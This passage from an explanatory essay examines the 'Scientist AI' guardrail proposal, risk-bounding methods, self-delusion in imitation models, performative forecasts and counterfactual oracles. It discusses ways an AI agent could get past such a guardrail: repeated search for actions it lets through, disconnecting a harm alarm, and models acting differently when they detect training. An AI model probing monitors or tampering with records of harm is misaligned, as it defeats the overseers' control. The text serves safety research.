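According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. This use would avoid direct competition with those systems, since a company could keep its agent and add the guardrail. The Predictor would still have to be capable enough to foresee the consequences of that agent's actions, and the company would have to accept that the guardrail might block something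 profitable.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. None of the three papers on its research page in late November 2026 reports an experiment on the design. One describes tests of ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers masked some of a model's internal activations during one sentence, or added noise to them, then asked the model to identify the sentence. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the same kind of masking in training, so a model might recognise when it is being trained and then behave differently in use.

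Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment: further training an ordinary language model on contextualized data with the new objective, then measuring its safety and accuracy. Although the full design would start from a random network, this experiment could still show whether contextualization reduces the deference to users' claims that Yao and colleagues found in every model trained only to predict text. To learn anything about R, researchers would also have to search for dangerous predictors among many networks with similar losses.

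## When predictions are used to choose actions

A prediction is useful because someone acts on it. The Scientist AI's guardrail, for example, blocks an action if the Predictor rates it as too risky, so a harmful action can get through if the Predictor underestimates its risk. A system that acts on its own predictions can also draw wrong conclusions from those actions, and a published prediction can change the event it describes.

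### A guardrail that passes a dangerous step

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant can speed up production with a risky step. Conditions are safe for it on 80% of days. The operators can tell from the sound of a pump, but nobody records this. They take the step on 95% of safe days and 5% of unsafe days. The step causes harm 90% of the time on unsafe days and never on safe ones. Over 1,000 days, this gives:

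| Conditions | Days | Days with the step | Days with harm | Days with harm if someone imposed the step every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 800 | 760 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 200 | 10 | 9 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 9 | 180 |

In the logs, harm followed 9 of 770 steps, or 1.2%. The plant then hands the controls to an AI agent that can't hear the pump, and adds a guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%. If the guardrail uses the estimate from the logs, it allows the step. An agent that takes the step every day causes harm on 18% of days.

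The operators' skill makes the step look safe in the logs, much as careful drivers' logs produced driving models that rarely predicted a crash. The Scientist AI's guardrail estimates the probability of harm if somebody imposes the action, which is the right quantity, but the logs don't determine it. They fit a theory in which a hidden condition makes the step dangerous on some days just as well as one in which the step causes harm 1.2% of the time, whatever the day.

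A Bayesian predictor averages over the theories. If it gives these two equal weight, it estimates the risk at 9.6%, and the guardrail blocks the step. If it gives the hidden condition a weight of only 10%, the estimate is 2.9%, and the guardrail allows the step. More logs of the same kind wouldn't change these weights, so the guardrail works here only if the predictor's initial weight on the hidden condition was at least 23%.

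*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest risk estimate among the plausible theories instead of the average. If one of those theories is correct, even if we don't know which, its risk estimate can't be above the highest one. An action that is safe enough by the highest estimate is therefore also safe enough according to the correct theory. In the plant, this guardrail would use the 18% estimate and block the step even if the hidden condition had a weight of only 10%.

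The guardrail ranks theories by probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories, provided α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. If that prior is 10% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005, so the guardrail has to count some very unlikely theories as plausible.

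The drawback is excessive caution. The researchers simulated a game with ten slot machines in which any reward above a limit caused an explosion and ended the game. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

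Worst-case bounds avoid the need for a prior. The operators skipped the step on 230 of the 1,000 days, and taking it might have caused harm on anywhere from none to all of those days. Imposing the step every day would therefore cause harm on 9 to 239 days, a risk of 0.9% to 23.9%. A guardrail that uses the upper bound blocks the step, but it would also block every other step that the operators skip on more than 5% of days, even harmless ones.

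*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) suggests that a guardrail with a range of risk estimates should be able to allow an action, refuse it, or defer the decision. Deferring makes sense here because the range extends from below the 5% limit to well above it. A person could then ask the operators why they skip the step on some days. If the plant started recording the sound of the pump, the guardrail could allow the step on safe days and block it on the others, which it could not do using any single estimate of the average risk.

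A trial would also reveal the danger. If the plant took the step on 20 randomly chosen days, the chance of seeing no harm would be only 2%. But the trial would cause harm three or four times on average, so it would be better to run it in a simulator or a small-scale copy of the process. The guardrail also needs labels showing which records came from the trial. If 100 imposed steps cause harm 18 times and somebody pools these results with the old logs, the combined data show harm after 27 of 870 steps, or 3.1%, and the step still passes.

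### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

Suppose the plant instead trains a sequence model on the logs and lets it run the controls. A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. This one can't distinguish safe days from unsafe ones, so it takes the step at random on 77% of days, matching the operators' overall rate. In the logs, 760 of the 770 steps fell on safe days, so after taking the step, the model predicts a 99% chance that conditions are safe. The real chance is still 80%, because the model's choice didn't depend on the conditions.

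*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake a self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert learns correctly that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is there, which is wrong half the time.

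Let θ be the fact that only the expert knew, a the action and o its result. The model updates its beliefs about θ as if the expert had acted:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

(The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.) The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which removes the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

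The model can then learn from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

The difference can reverse the lesson of a failure. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert who knows which of five slot machines is best. The expert plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose that the model, which starts with a belief of 20% in each machine, plays machine 3 and loses:

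| How the model treats its own choice | Weight for machine 3 | Weight for each other machine | New belief that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 33% |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8% |

If the model treats its choice as evidence, losing on machine 3 makes it more confident that machine 3 is the best. Ortega and colleagues ran this version and one that treats choices as interventions three times each, with 20 plays per run. The model that treated choices as evidence spent most of its plays on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. The model that treated them as interventions tried several machines and ended up mainly on the best one in all three.

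A chatbot can make this mistake with its own sentences. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, and then reads that sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu, the guess becomes a reason to repeat the claim. The problem can spread to later models if developers train them on AI-written text without marking who wrote it.

Conditioning a model's predictions on success can cause a similar error. Records of success come disproportionately from cases that were favourable for reasons the model can't observe, so the model may wrongly infer that its own situation is favourable too.

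None of this matters if the actor had no knowledge hidden from the model. With glass boxes, the prize's location would be in the model's input before it chose, so its choice would add no information. Lampinen and colleagues' network could safely learn from its expert because the expert worked out the best action from experiments whose results the network also received. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small whenever the observations reveal most of what the actor knew, which may be true of many practical tasks. The effect is more serious when a prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot get more information.

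Dropping the middle factor requires a model that represents θ separately, and an ordinary sequence model doesn't. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a different way to train a sequence model. The model predicts the expert's next action, then takes its own action. The expert shows what they would have done, and the model learns from the expert's action while the episode continues from the model's. The model gradually learns to copy the expert without treating its own actions as the expert's.

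A passive learner can't use this method, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model's action. If the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording is no longer useful. Another recording might start with box 2, but that expert opened box 2 because the prize was there. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of events would have this problem. The learner needs assumptions about what the expert knew, as it does when it estimates a treatment's effect from a ward's records.

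### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the probability of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they panic and the probability is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would therefore both be accurate. Researchers call this performative prediction because publishing the forecast helps bring about the outcome.

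More data won't help the newspaper choose between the two. If it published 40% and retrained its model on what followed, its forecast would move to 5% and stay there. If it started at 60%, the forecast would settle at 95%.

In other cases, no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank whenever the published risk is one half or more, which cuts the risk to 5%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 95%. Any published figure is then wrong by at least 45 points. As Heitzig recounts, economists debated for decades whether such problems made public predictions of social events impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that an accurate forecast exists if the public's reaction changes continuously with the forecast.

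A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may prefer one accurate forecast to another if its forecasts affect the outcome. Suppose a forecast of 99% would cause a panic that makes a bank run 99% likely, while a forecast of 5% would leave the run 5% likely. The expected squared error of an accurate forecast p is p × (1 − p), which is about 0.048 for the 5% forecast and 0.010 for the 99% forecast. The forecaster scores better by causing the panic, because the outcome is then more certain.

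An inaccurate forecast may even earn a higher reward than an accurate one. Suppose that publishing a probability p makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Publishing 100% makes the event 80% likely, which lowers the expected error to 0.20. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty has such cases. The paper also shows that, when there are two possible outcomes, rules can be designed to keep the best-scoring forecast close to an accurate one, as long as the forecast's influence is limited. It proves that this is impossible in general for more than two outcomes.

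This problem can arise even if developers don't deliberately train a system to influence events. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), it could arise if a model searches for the prediction with the highest expected score, or if developers or markets select the models whose forecasts come true most often. Consequence-invariant training rules out that kind of selection. But the newspaper still has to publish either 5% or 95%, and the predictor's training provides no basis for choosing between them.

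Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the program around the Scientist AI's Predictor. The program must follow written rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the accurate forecast with the lower predicted harm, and under that rule the program would publish 5%. If no forecast is accurate, it can pick the one with the smallest error.

Heitzig argues that an oracle should not be left to choose between accurate answers, since "choosing among them is an act", and proposes that it report a range of probabilities instead. The range must include the probability the event would have if the oracle gave no answer, and any probability that would result if readers acted on any part of the range. The oracle reports the smallest such range.

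Suppose the probability of a run would be 30% if the newspaper published nothing. Publishing any figure from 5% to 30% would keep depositors calm and lower the risk to 5%, so the range is 5% to 30%. If the probability without a forecast were 60%, the range would be 60% to 95%, and publishing it would cause a panic. Heitzig's rule leaves the oracle no choice of answer, but the answer can still do harm. Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence events, because people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them.

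### Forecasting a world in which nobody reads the answer

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to train one as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually, people do see the answer. The oracle shuts down with no reward before they read it.
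3. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody has read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Its best strategy is to report the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed hidden, but not when people read them.

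Heitzig argues that the oracle therefore describes the wrong situation, one in which nobody reads its forecast. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so such a forecast is of limited use. It can also cause harm, even if the oracle has no motive to cause any. If the risk of a bank run would be 60% with the forecast hidden, the oracle reports 60%, and depositors panic when they read it, which makes a run more likely.

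The design also limits which questions people can ask. If they ask whether a new treatment works, someone must test the treatment whenever the system hides the answer, because otherwise there is no outcome to score. People also must not consult a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then forecast a world in which they act on the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that chooses its answer by planning in an imagined world where its screen stays blank, and warns that consulting a second oracle would make its answers harder to interpret too.

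Another option, from *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible reaction. The newspaper could ask how likely the bank is to fail if depositors withdraw 2% of its money, and if they withdraw 30%. The forecast affects the bank only through its depositors, so once the question specifies what they do, publishing a forecast can't change the correct answer. Someone still has to judge how depositors will respond to the two forecasts.

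### From predictor to agent

A predictor becomes part of an agent when a program repeatedly uses its predictions to choose the action that would best achieve some goal, then carries that action out. V-JEPA 2's planner controlled a robot arm in a similar way.

The program can bring back incentives that the predictor's training excluded. Suppose it searches for the announcement with the smallest expected error, and announcing a 99% chance of a run would cause a panic that makes a run 99% likely. The program will then announce 99% and cause the panic. This requires only that the predictor correctly report what would follow from each announcement, not that it prefer a panic.

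Search also makes a guardrail more likely to let a harmful action through. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent. An agent that proposes 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An agent that learns which kinds of action get through will need fewer attempts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems with their own guardrail.

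They also consider an agent that interferes with the record of harm. Suppose an alarm in the plant records every harmful result. As long as the alarm works, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts the alarm fit the data equally well. According to the second theory, an agent could make any action safe by disconnecting the alarm. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm among plausible theories can keep both. It can then block the first attempt to disconnect the alarm if the theory about harm counts tampering as harmful.

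The arrangement still has some safety advantages over an agent trained by trial and error to achieve results. If the argument for consequence-invariant training is right, the predictor doesn't try to bring about any outcome, so it won't continue to pursue a bad goal after engineers remove that goal from the planning program. In an agent trained on the results of its actions, the goal may be in the same network that makes the predictions, where it is much harder to find and remove.

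The goal is also explicit, so an auditor of the plant could read that the program maximises output and rejects any action with an estimated risk above 5%. This makes the goal easier to criticise, but it can still be a bad one. The program would take the dangerous step every day if the estimated risk were 1.2%.

The 1.2% estimate doesn't look wrong by itself, but an auditor who traced it back to the logs would see that the operators had skipped the step on 230 days, and could ask them why.
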